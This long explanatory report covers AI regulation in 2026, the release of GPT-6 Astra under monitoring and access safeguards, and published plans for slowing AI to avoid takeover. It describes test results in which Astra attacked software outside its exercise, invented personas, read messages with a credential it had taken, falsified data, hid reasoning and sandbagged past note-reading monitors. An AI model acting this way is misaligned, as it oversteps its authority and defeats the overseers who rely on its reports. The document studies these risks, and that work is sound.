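Alex Bores, a member of New York's State Assembly, thinks the companies' public requests don't match what they do in private. He wrote of "a long history of tech companies messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. In July, Altman had told reporters that independent auditing by the federal government "makes a lot of sense". A company could honestly prefer one national audit to many state ones, but if no national law passes, defeating the state versions would leave it with no mandatory audit.

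OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments hadn't yet required, including a formal policy on publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, acknowledged that it didn't have such a policy at the time, but said, "My preferred policy is to have one."

Anthropic's position on state law is stronger. Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. He also opposes shielding companies from lawsuits merely because they follow the rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that regulation could create "a sort of false baseline of safety". He argued that companies would do only what the government required, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. Keeping companies liable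 for careless harm partly answers this objection, because it would give them a reason to do more. Liability gives less protection against the worst outcomes, though, because a catastrophe could leave nobody able to sue.

Thierer also doubted that officials could use a shutdown power quickly enough in a real emergency. California's lawsuit came 119 days after OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in, which supports his doubt, although California had no shutdown power.

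### The position in December

Neither federal bill appears to have reached a vote in the full House by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December, but called the process "frustratingly slow". Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January.

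Democrats will then control both chambers, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more willing to legislate. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the old Congress ends and is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to let states keep stricter rules, which would remove one of the main objections to it. A week later she had not published new bill text.

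Trump could veto any of these, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, so a law still needs many Republican votes. The best prospect may be a bill with a Republican sponsor whom Trump has supported. He has endorsed Obernolte several times (*This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). But Obernolte's bill, at least as introduced, doesn't include the power Amodei asked for to hold back an unverified system.

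New York's law takes effect on 1 January whatever Congress does. Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model the same month if it is satisfied with its security and alignment work, and the law would not require it to wait longer.

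## Releasing GPT-6 Astra under heavier safeguards

A leader can't count on a law arriving before its lead runs out. It may instead release a system it hasn't verified and try to limit the harm by restricting who may use it, what it will do and what it can reach, and by monitoring it closely. In the running example, with a 4-month lead and 10 months of checks to do, the leader would release its system in month 4 and rely on these safeguards for the remaining 6 months of checks.

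Safeguards are meant to stop a harmful attempt from succeeding, so a developer can build them before it knows what the system would try. Releasing the system also brings in money that can help fund safety work, which is expensive. OpenAI reported that one part of its automated search for weaknesses in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. Rodriguez points out that a company that holds back risks losing customers, investors and its best researchers, and with them its influence over how the industry behaves. Customers also give a model real work, so monitoring its use can produce evidence that is unavailable from staged tests.

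OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026, and its published safety reports make it the best-documented case of this approach.

### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its competitor clause, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, and Critical is the highest. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for cybersecurity, either of which is enough:

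- The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- The model can devise new ways of attacking well-defended targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In February OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High, the level below Critical. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it decided that Astra had reached that level.

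Much of the evidence came from OpenAI's own experts, who asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser and gave it no hints. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, Astra had a working attack after 29 hours on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Outside evidence was a little weaker. OpenAI invited the security company Irregular to test the model, and Irregular's report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, describes challenges that use current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

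The Critical threshold is based on a model's capabilities, so even a perfectly aligned model could cross it. Any model that crosses it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both during development and after release. OpenAI has to plan for malicious customers and for the model doing harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI says this calls for a very high standard of alignment, but the framework doesn't require the company to verify alignment before releasing a Critical model.

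### What OpenAI added, and who got what

OpenAI first tightened controls on its own use of Astra. It encrypted stored copies of the model and required each new version to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. It also began monitoring all internal work in which Astra used tools, and the monitor can call in a person to stop the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results as reasons for the urgency. The same concerns led to the August training pause.

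OpenAI trained the customer version of Astra to refuse dangerous requests more often. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison is biased toward Astra because OpenAI had generated the prompts to defeat earlier models. Separate programs scan conversations and block dangerous answers, and OpenAI can switch suspicious accounts to a stricter setting or ban them.

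The biggest addition was a misalignment monitor for outside customers, modelled on the one OpenAI uses internally. It checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is going beyond what the user asked, for example by sending sensitive data somewhere without permission. If it finds something serious, it can pause or end the task. OpenAI promised this monitoring wherever outside customers let Astra use tools. But the monitor runs alongside Astra without approving each step, so Astra could do harm before the monitor intervened. In some products the monitor can send an alert but can't stop the task, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may miss misaligned behaviour.

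OpenAI gave most customers Astra's general abilities but blocked advanced hacking help. A small group of testers got the advanced cybersecurity features first, and vetted defenders were to get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Asked to write small programs proving that a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of requests with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such programs to decide which flaws to fix first, and attackers would want them too. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a test of more advanced cyber work. Vetted life-science organisations have a similar programme for biology.

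Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The company said it would adjust them over time to reduce interruptions.

### What testers saw Astra do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. AISI was watching for supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that the target relies on.

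Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results AISI published on 28 September. Astra completed a supply chain attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs. In some runs it invented people to win the trust of the software's developers. The system card's figures are lower, probably because AISI based them on a different mix of scenarios.

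| Test and conditions | GPT-6 Astra | Earlier OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's September report: completed a supply-chain attack outside the exercise, cyber classifiers off | 29.2% of runs | GPT-5.6 Sol 6.3%, GPT-5.5 none |
| AISI in the system card: attacked outside targets when the instructions didn't mention the internet | 60 of 499 runs | Not given |
| The same, with instructions that more explicitly ruled out the internet | 2 of 500 runs | Not given |
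| OpenAI: attacked a planted target instead of doing a very hard task, production safeguards off | No runs | GPT-5.6 Sol 55.4% |
| OpenAI: serious misconduct flagged in simulated coding work for its own staff | 34 of 54,218 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol 73 |
| Apollo Research: falsified data in a simulated research task | 17 of 10,000 runs | GPT-5.6 Sol 36 of 100 |

Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models, but worse in AISI's tests. Part of the difference may be skill, since a model has to be good at hacking to complete an attack. The tests also drew on different incidents. OpenAI built its planted-target test after the Hugging Face break-in. It didn't train Astra on that test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. AISI based its scenarios on recent cases in which models had attacked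 real open-source software. Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of misconduct but not a related kind, which is the weakness Pachocki sees in rewarding good conduct during training.

The rate fell from 12% to 0.4% when AISI made it more explicit that the internet was off limits. Astra also asked for permission in 81% of the cases AISI examined, which the older models never did. It got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement and sometimes took that as approval, even when it had written in its notes that the reply was automatic. The same situation might arise when a customer leaves an agent running overnight.

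OpenAI's flagged cases are less dramatic but closer to normal use. In one, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read messages. Serious flags were rare, at about 0.06% of tasks, but a million tasks would produce about 630 of them.

### Recognising tests and hiding reasoning

In Apollo's tests, Astra's notes showed that it suspected a test in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest. Rodriguez's statement that Astra could tell about half the time appears to come from that last figure. Astra's rate was much lower, 9.6%, when OpenAI replayed tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, but those models' rate in the original conversations was only 0.76%. These figures count only suspicions that the models wrote down.

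AISI thought this was the main limitation of its results. If Astra attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had attacked real targets after wrongly stating that parts of their surroundings were simulated. AISI concluded that Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

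Astra's written reasoning, which OpenAI relies on to monitor it, has also become less useful, because Astra can do considerably more thinking than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing it down. AISI gave models competition maths problems, with difficulty measured in minutes, and didn't let them write any notes. Astra solved half the problems at a difficulty of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra's figure may be too high if it had seen some of the problems in training.

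Astra can also control what it writes in its notes. When AISI told the models to follow a rule in their notes, such as using a particular style, Astra complied in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. AISI could still generally understand Astra's notes, but they were more compressed and contained more phrases with no clear meaning.

OpenAI then tested its monitors by telling the models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the notes caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If Astra tried this without being told to, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

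Monitoring worked much better when the misconduct involved visible actions. Monitors with access to Astra's actions as well as its writing caught every attack on the planted target. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide long, complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. So the monitors seem adequate at catching conspicuous sabotage but poor at catching quiet underperformance, which looks the same as an honest mistake.

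### Whether testers could say Astra was safe

The testers' published findings are narrower than Rodriguez's claim that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. Apollo had three days with a nearly finished version and could read its reasoning for two of them. Because the time was short and Astra often suspected it was being tested, Apollo thought the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence that Astra was aligned or misaligned. That is close to Rodriguez's claim, but Apollo was judging only its own results.

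AISI also said it hadn't finished testing how well monitors could follow Astra through long tasks, and it made no overall claim about that. It did report misconduct in simulation, but it found no instance of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. Irregular measured Astra's hacking skill, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio measured its biological skill and how well its safeguards worked. Neither tried to judge its alignment. No outside tester vouched for Astra's alignment, but the testers as a group didn't tell OpenAI that they couldn't judge its safety.

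OpenAI included these findings in its system card. Six days after the release, it added a warning that finding no failures in a test doesn't show that a model will be reliable elsewhere. OpenAI said it went ahead because Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. That is a reasonable argument for replacing the older model. But GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, so it is a low standard, and a more capable model can do more damage each time it fails.

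### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's two versions

In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release, planned for October, of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to doubts about whether existing safeguards would be enough for future models.

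OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 when it could have put the model behind the safeguards it had just built for Astra, which suggests that it doesn't treat them as a full substitute for alignment. But it doesn't appear to have published the test results or the failure rate it would accept. AISI reported at about the same time that Astra had also left its authorised scope, and Astra stayed on sale. Outsiders can't tell how much worse GPT-6.1 was, or predict what OpenAI would do with the next model that falls between the two. Shelving a public release also doesn't prevent a company from using the model internally.

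Anthropic sells one model in two versions. Claude Fable is for general customers and has stronger safeguards, while Claude Mythos is for approved customers and has fewer. In its June system card for version 5 of both, Anthropic judged that Mythos without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though not enough to cross its threshold for new biological or chemical weapons. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says the US government helped write the access programme for the biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1. If so, Anthropic didn't decide alone who could be trusted with them.

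OpenAI's access tiers work in much the same way. Both companies are mainly deciding which people to trust, which does little about a model that can't be trusted itself. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a hidden tendency to misbehave would probably be present in both. Approved customers would then use that model for the most sensitive work with the fewest restrictions. Anthropic's November hold on general releases suggests that it also had doubts about catching misuse.

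### Misuse by customers

Safeguards have worked best against misuse by customers. SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and still answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. OpenAI hired four private teams to look for ways around the safeguards. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure, but OpenAI's own automated searches found some, which it then worked to fix.

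These safeguards don't have to be perfect. Someone trying to build a weapon needs help with many steps, and each request gives the company another chance to refuse, notice a pattern or close the account. They also can't see how the monitor works, and the company can improve it after each attempt.

But much now depends on these safeguards. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In results published in early December, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

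Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes, among other caveats, that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were watching the network, and that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI named the safeguards and monitoring on public models among the remaining obstacles for a real attacker. A single failure of those safeguards could do more damage as the models improve.

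### Misalignment and internal use

A monitor watching a misaligned system has to rely on evidence that the system itself produces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unverified system makes 60 harmful attempts during the leader's remaining 6 months of checks. A monitor that stops 95% of them lets 3 through. If the system hides well enough that the monitor stops only half, 30 get through. The developer can measure the 95% rate by telling a model to misbehave, but the 50% rate depends on how the model behaves when it is trying to avoid notice, which is part of what the developer hasn't verified.

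Safeguards that restrict what the system can reach are a partial answer, because they don't depend on knowing its intentions. An agent without internet access, for example, can't attack outside software. AISI therefore recommended isolation as well as monitoring, but warned that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

Internal use is the other weak point, because release safeguards apply only to the released product. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but its agents were running without some of them. Fortune (2026) linked OpenAI's extra monitoring of agents to its slowness in noticing the attack.

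OpenAI has now done some testing of that internal monitoring. It told Astra to sabotage a reconstruction of OpenAI's systems without being noticed, for example by switching off monitoring. A monitor built for the test, which could see everything Astra did, caught nearly every attempt. The production monitor didn't always raise its most urgent alarm, the one that calls the security team. When AISI tested Astra without prompting it to sabotage safety research, it didn't do so. Still, a leader has the most to lose in internal use, because a model that helps build or check its successor could do lasting harm by quietly doing poor work.

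### Time for verification, or a replacement for it

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, calls alignment the "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer. The system card goes further and says there is "no substitute" for the model's underlying alignment.

Safeguards give the company time to verify alignment, but their benefit depends on how it uses that time. Some of OpenAI's work since August serves that purpose. It delayed parts of Astra's development, is investigating why the model's reasoning became harder to monitor, and is looking for methods that don't depend on written notes. Monitoring Astra's use by real customers should also provide evidence that Apollo and AISI lacked, because the model has less reason to suspect a test there.

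But OpenAI didn't wait for the answers before making more capable systems and finding more uses for Astra. On 29 September it added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. By 19 November, 77 days after Astra's release began, it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. If each system took 10 months to verify, as in the example, three more would arrive at that pace before the first was verified. It's doubtful that the checks would carry over from one system to the next, since Astra's reasoning was much harder to monitor than the previous generation's.

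Releasing a system can also shorten the time that its safeguards are supposed to provide. Competitors can learn from a released model's answers, as Chinese developers do, and the income funds the next model as well as safety work. To make sure it uses the time for verification, a leader could commit to finishing specified checks before it trains or releases a successor. OpenAI has taken a step in that direction by promising that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. It hasn't said what the limit is.

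## Published plans that put the options in order

OpenAI worked out much of its response to Astra as problems came up. Several writers have tried to plan a leader's response in advance, including what it should do first, what should make it change course, and what it should fall back on.

These plans are judgements and invented scenarios, not evidence of what would happen, and the percentages in them are their authors' guesses. But the plans rest on stated assumptions, and the events of 2026 have tested some of them.

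### Plans sorted by political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, sorts scenarios by how much governments and companies want to deal with misaligned AI, since that determines how much time there is for safety work. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about 10 years. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of 1 to 3 years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of 2 to 9 months to work on the problem. In Plan D, hardly anyone in charge is interested, and a small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power.

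Greenblatt's Plan C covers a leader with a 4-month lead. The company aims for a rapid handoff to AI systems, and Greenblatt accepts that the handoff may be "janky". This seems to be a lower bar than verified alignment. The company would have to trust its AI enough to let it carry on the safety research before it could trust it with everything.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, a fictional company has a similar lead, with rivals 3 to 9 months behind. The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the scenario as a forecast. In the story, AI takes over the whole job of building better AI in 2027. The scenario has two endings, one in which the United States and China keep racing and people lose control, and another in which there is a slowdown.

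### The AI 2040 plans

In July 2026 the same group published a recommendation. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultancy's guide to the 90-page document, describes the order of events in the plan its authors prefer, also called Plan A:

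1. In 2029 the owners of large data centres and their chip suppliers declare what they have bought and sold. Each country inspects the other's sites. Developers stop all new training but keep running existing models.
2. By the end of that year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power, and most of the world has joined.
3. In 2030 research restarts under four principles. Developers slow down whenever safety requires it, publish almost all their research, let many companies and countries catch up, and rely on bigger data centres more than on better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm.
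4. In 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field, and developers stop making it more capable while they work on alignment.
5. In 2040 regulators gradually let the move to superintelligence resume.

The authors also sketched what the United States might do instead. The lead times in the table come from the two 2025 documents where they give one, and the rest comes mainly from AI 2040. Eli Lifland, one of AI 2040's six authors, estimated the percentages for plans that start in early 2029.

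| Plan | Lead or time assumed | How much goes to safety | What changes the course | Role of government | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 10 years | As much as safety needs | AI matches top experts, which starts a second pause | The US and China agree and inspect each other | 72% |
| B: government secures a lead, in AI 2040 by sabotaging China | 1–3 years | The widened lead | The conflict escalates until the president must hand over to AI or risk war | The US merges its laboratories' projects | 50% |
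| C+: rules at home | At least 2 months of slowdown | The time the rules buy | Regulators' decisions | Domestic regulation and export controls | 45% |
| C: spend the company's lead (leads into the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*) | 2–9 months, or 3–9 in the 2025 scenario | Part of the lead, at least 1 month | Competitors catch up and the leader resumes | No domestic regulation | 40% |
| D: race (leads into the race ending) | No lead set aside | At least 1% of resources | Nothing | Light regulation | 25% |
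| S: shut down | At least a few years | All frontier progress stops | The agreement collapses | A global moratorium | Not estimated |

Lifland told readers he was "very much not confident" in the exact figures, only in the conclusion that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. Hamamoto reports that Lifland and his co-authors disagree about the chance of a takeover under Plan C. Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen put it at roughly 70%, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about half, Brendan Halstead at a third, and Greenblatt, who also worked on AI 2040, at 20%. That 50-point range is slightly wider than the 47 points between the best and worst plans in Lifland's estimates, so a leader can't use these percentages to judge how dangerous Plan C is. They do show that people who disagree about the danger can still rank the plans in much the same order, though these people worked on the same project, so their rankings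 aren't independent.

The five authors who gave odds on which plan will happen put Plan A at 3 to 15% and Plan C at 10 to 20%. All five thought Plan D was the most likely, at 25 to 50%.

### The running example under Plan C and Plan A

Plan C is the only plan a company can carry out by itself. In the AI 2040 version, talks with China fail because the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The leading laboratory reluctantly pauses just before AI can automate all of its research, and competitors catch up. The companies tell the president that they can put 20% of their computing power into safety and still move faster than China, and work resumes.

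With a 4-month lead and 10 months of checks to do, the leader would therefore go ahead in month 4 with 6 months of checks left. If it followed Greenblatt's version, it might use the 4 months to check only whether its system is fit to do safety research. If that system then worked three times as fast as people, the remaining 6 months of checks would take 2. But the leader would be relying on an unverified system for those checks, and a monitor that read only Astra's notes missed most of the mistakes Astra made deliberately.

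Under Plan A, the leader pushes for a halt that covers everyone. If training stops everywhere before month 4, the rival is still behind when the leader finishes in month 10. In the scenario, governments need most of a year to become confident about each other's chips, so both sides have to stop before either can fully check that the other has.

The two plans give opposite advice about whether the leader should keep its methods secret. Plan C depends on secrecy, because a rival that copied the leader's methods would shorten the lead that the leader is using up. Plan A requires developers to publish nearly all of their research once work restarts, so that outsiders can look for hidden faults and dozens of companies can reach the frontier. If the leader published everything in month 1 and the talks then failed, it would have neither an agreement nor a lead. It could instead promise to publish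 if a deal takes effect, and protect its methods until then.

The plans also differ in what the leader gets for finishing. Under Plan C, it has whatever commercial position it managed to keep. Under Plan A, it ends month 10 with a verified system, few secrets and about ten years in which nobody may build AI much more capable than humans. A company would lobby for that only if it cared a lot about safety or greatly feared Plan D. Plan A is presented as unlikely, so a leader that prefers it would still have to prepare for Plan C, which is close to the position Scott Alexander took against unilateral pauses.

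### Counting safety work instead of months

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a LessWrong post by one of the AI 2040 authors, argues that the length of a slowdown is an imperfect measure of how much it helps. A well-run 5-year slowdown could reduce the danger more than a badly run 10-year one. Three things matter more directly: how much safety research AI can do, whether researchers are studying the kind of system that will turn out to be dangerous, and how large a "safety tax" developers can bear, meaning the extra computing power needed to use a safer but less efficient method.

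A tax might apply to unwritten reasoning such as Astra's. A developer could refuse to build models that reason this way and instead use more computing power to reach the same ability.

In Anthropic's example of a normal year, a developer's effective scale grows ninefold, so 4 months of progress is worth a factor of 9^(4/12), or about 2.1. By this rough calculation, a leader 4 months ahead could choose a method that needs twice the computing power and end up about level with its rival. A method that needs five times as much would set it back nearly 9 months. If both companies had to use equally demanding methods, neither would lose ground to the other.

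The plans differ far more in safety work than in time. AI 2040 gives Plan A about six years between AI that can automate coding and AI capable of a takeover, compared with one year under Plan D, and a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200. Under Plan C the period lasts about 1.1 years, only a month or so longer than under Plan D, yet Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 40%, up from 25%. If he is right, most of that gain must come from how the company uses the time.

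The post's author puts the chance of a great future at 95% under a well-executed Plan A, 50% under a slowdown that only caps computing power, and 20% under Plan D. Lifland's figure for Plan A is 42%, but it averages over good and bad execution. The author also warns that pausing too early, or using a pause badly, can leave the world worse off. The pause uses up political support and lead time while chips keep piling up, so any race that follows is faster.

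### When waiting stops being worth it

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, discusses the downsides of delay in the tenth essay of his series on solving the alignment problem. He separates "burning a lead", which means slowing down without falling behind, from "dropping out of the race". A company that burns its lead gains only as much time as the lead provides. If it drops out, it can keep sharing safety research, but the danger from everyone still racing remains.

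He first imagines a world in which everyone slows down together and can restart whenever that makes sense. Even then, delay does harm if safe superintelligence would save lives. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worth it as long as it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive now and to future generations.

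For the 6 months that the leader is short, the figure would be between 0.05 and 0.5 points. Checks that might uncover a serious fault in a new frontier system would probably reduce the risk by much more than that. In year 8 of a long pause, further checks might not, because researchers would already have found most of what they could. Carlsmith therefore rejects demands for formal proof, or near-total agreement among experts, before work restarts. He would keep asking whether the next stretch of delay would still reduce the risk enough to justify it.

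That calculation leaves out the competitor. In another of Carlsmith's examples, with invented numbers, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. Holding back therefore adds 10 percentage points of risk if the competitor rushes, while rushing adds 40 if the competitor would have held back. Counting only extinction, holding back is better when the competitor is more than 20% likely to do the same. That threshold is much lower than the 57% that followed from RogerDearnaley's more hopeful figures.

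Carlsmith argues that this race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other will, than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If so, a country that announces that its rival will certainly cheat may help to make that true. But he adds that a competitor who doesn't believe in the danger will race whatever anyone else does.

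He sees several ways in which holding back could do more harm than good:

- It could concentrate power. This worries him little when a company spends its own lead, or when a national regulator approves models without building any. It worries him a lot when enforcement depends on a single worldwide project or on one country's military dominance.
- It could hand an advantage to authoritarian states, if democratic ones slow down more.
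- It could provoke a political backlash, or let chips and ideas build up and then make progress jump when work resumes.

Restarting is a particular problem between countries. Someone has to judge the evidence that the next system is safe, and that evidence may contain valuable secrets. Within one country, a neutral regulator can review it. Carlsmith can't identify a body that both the United States and China would trust not to leak those secrets.

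Pauses would also become less effective over time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would match it in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause, though AI doing the research could speed it up again. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled chips could hold back dangerous systems for at least a few years. He would lower the safety standard if unapproved projects began to catch up, and he accepts that it could eventually be time to go ahead even though "significant residual misalignment risk remains in play".

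For a company, Carlsmith's approach leads to something like Anthropic's rule, but with a different burden of proof. Anthropic's duty to delay applies only when there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Carlsmith would have decision-makers weigh each further delay against its downsides, so uncertainty about how close a rival is would not end the duty by itself.

### What happens if the deal collapses

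AI 2040 raises the same concern. One of its authors estimated a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or degrade badly within 10 years, and the LessWrong post put the risk from a secret project that overtakes the agreement, or is about to, at around 20%. AI 2040 favors Plan A over a complete shutdown mainly because its authors expect either agreement to be fragile, and researchers would have learned more under Plan A by the time it failed.

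Plan A's safeguard is to put new data centres where the other side could seize them, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the agreement fell apart, each country would destroy its own chips rather than let the other take them, and both would return to a smaller agreed stock. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the United States could copy out its models and algorithms first and keep its advantage. The arrangement would also depend on both governments remaining convinced that a fast race was too dangerous, even after a change of president. Alexander, who helped write the scenario and calls it "a wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), thinks the biggest danger is going so slowly that the deal falls apart. According to Hamamoto, Alexander points out that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years.

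### How the assumptions have held up

The 2025 plans were about right on the length of a company's lead. Public measures now suggest a lead of three to four months, near the bottom of the ranges that Greenblatt and *AI 2027* assumed. A leader should probably plan for the short end of Plan C.

The forecasts of speed have held up slightly less well. In August the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in its 2027 scenario. AI 2040 used a slower timetable, with AI fully automating AI research in 2030, but Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, may already expect a faster one. He told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that he saw about a 50% chance of full automation by the end of 2028. If that happens, Plan A's talks in 2029 would start too late. Anthropic's statement in November that it had met its own threshold for automated research also favours the shorter timetable,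 but that threshold is much lower than full automation.

In the AI 2040 scenario, an American president proposes the halt and China accepts. At Shenzhen in November 2026, however, Xi asked for safety coordination and Trump opposed global rules. Xi's request weakens the claim that China would never agree to a halt, but a general request for coordination is much less than agreeing to let foreign inspectors into data centres.

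Hamamoto thinks the present is closest to Plan D, and some details match. Transparency in that plan consists mostly of long reports on each model, briefings for officials and outside auditors, which fairly describes system cards, embedded evaluators and the White House accord. Anthropic's six-week delay partly fits Plan C instead, which Lifland defines as a company-led slowdown of at least a month. The fit is only partial because Plan C's slowdown comes when AI is about to automate AI research, and because Anthropic continued smaller-scale work.

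The authors have already changed their order of steps. In August they suggested that it might be better to start with rules for American companies and extend them abroad later, partly because Chinese developers would then have less to copy. One of their options would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In the running example, the leader couldn't use its new system to automate research until month 9. The rival could still finish its own system in month 4, as it could under Amodei's proposal, but couldn't use it to automate research until month 13. The leader's wait would cover 9 of its 10 months of checks, compared with 3 at most under Amodei's proposal.

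Another option would reserve perhaps 70% of a company's computing power for serving customers and 25% for published safety work, leaving 5% for everything else. Kokotajlo asked the Senate for a milder limit, which would cut the share of computing power that leading laboratories use for AI research and development from an estimated half or so to around 10%. Either limit would slow every American company at once, so the leader would keep more of its lead over them, though not over developers abroad. The authors acknowledge that none of these proposals is as well developed as AI 2040.
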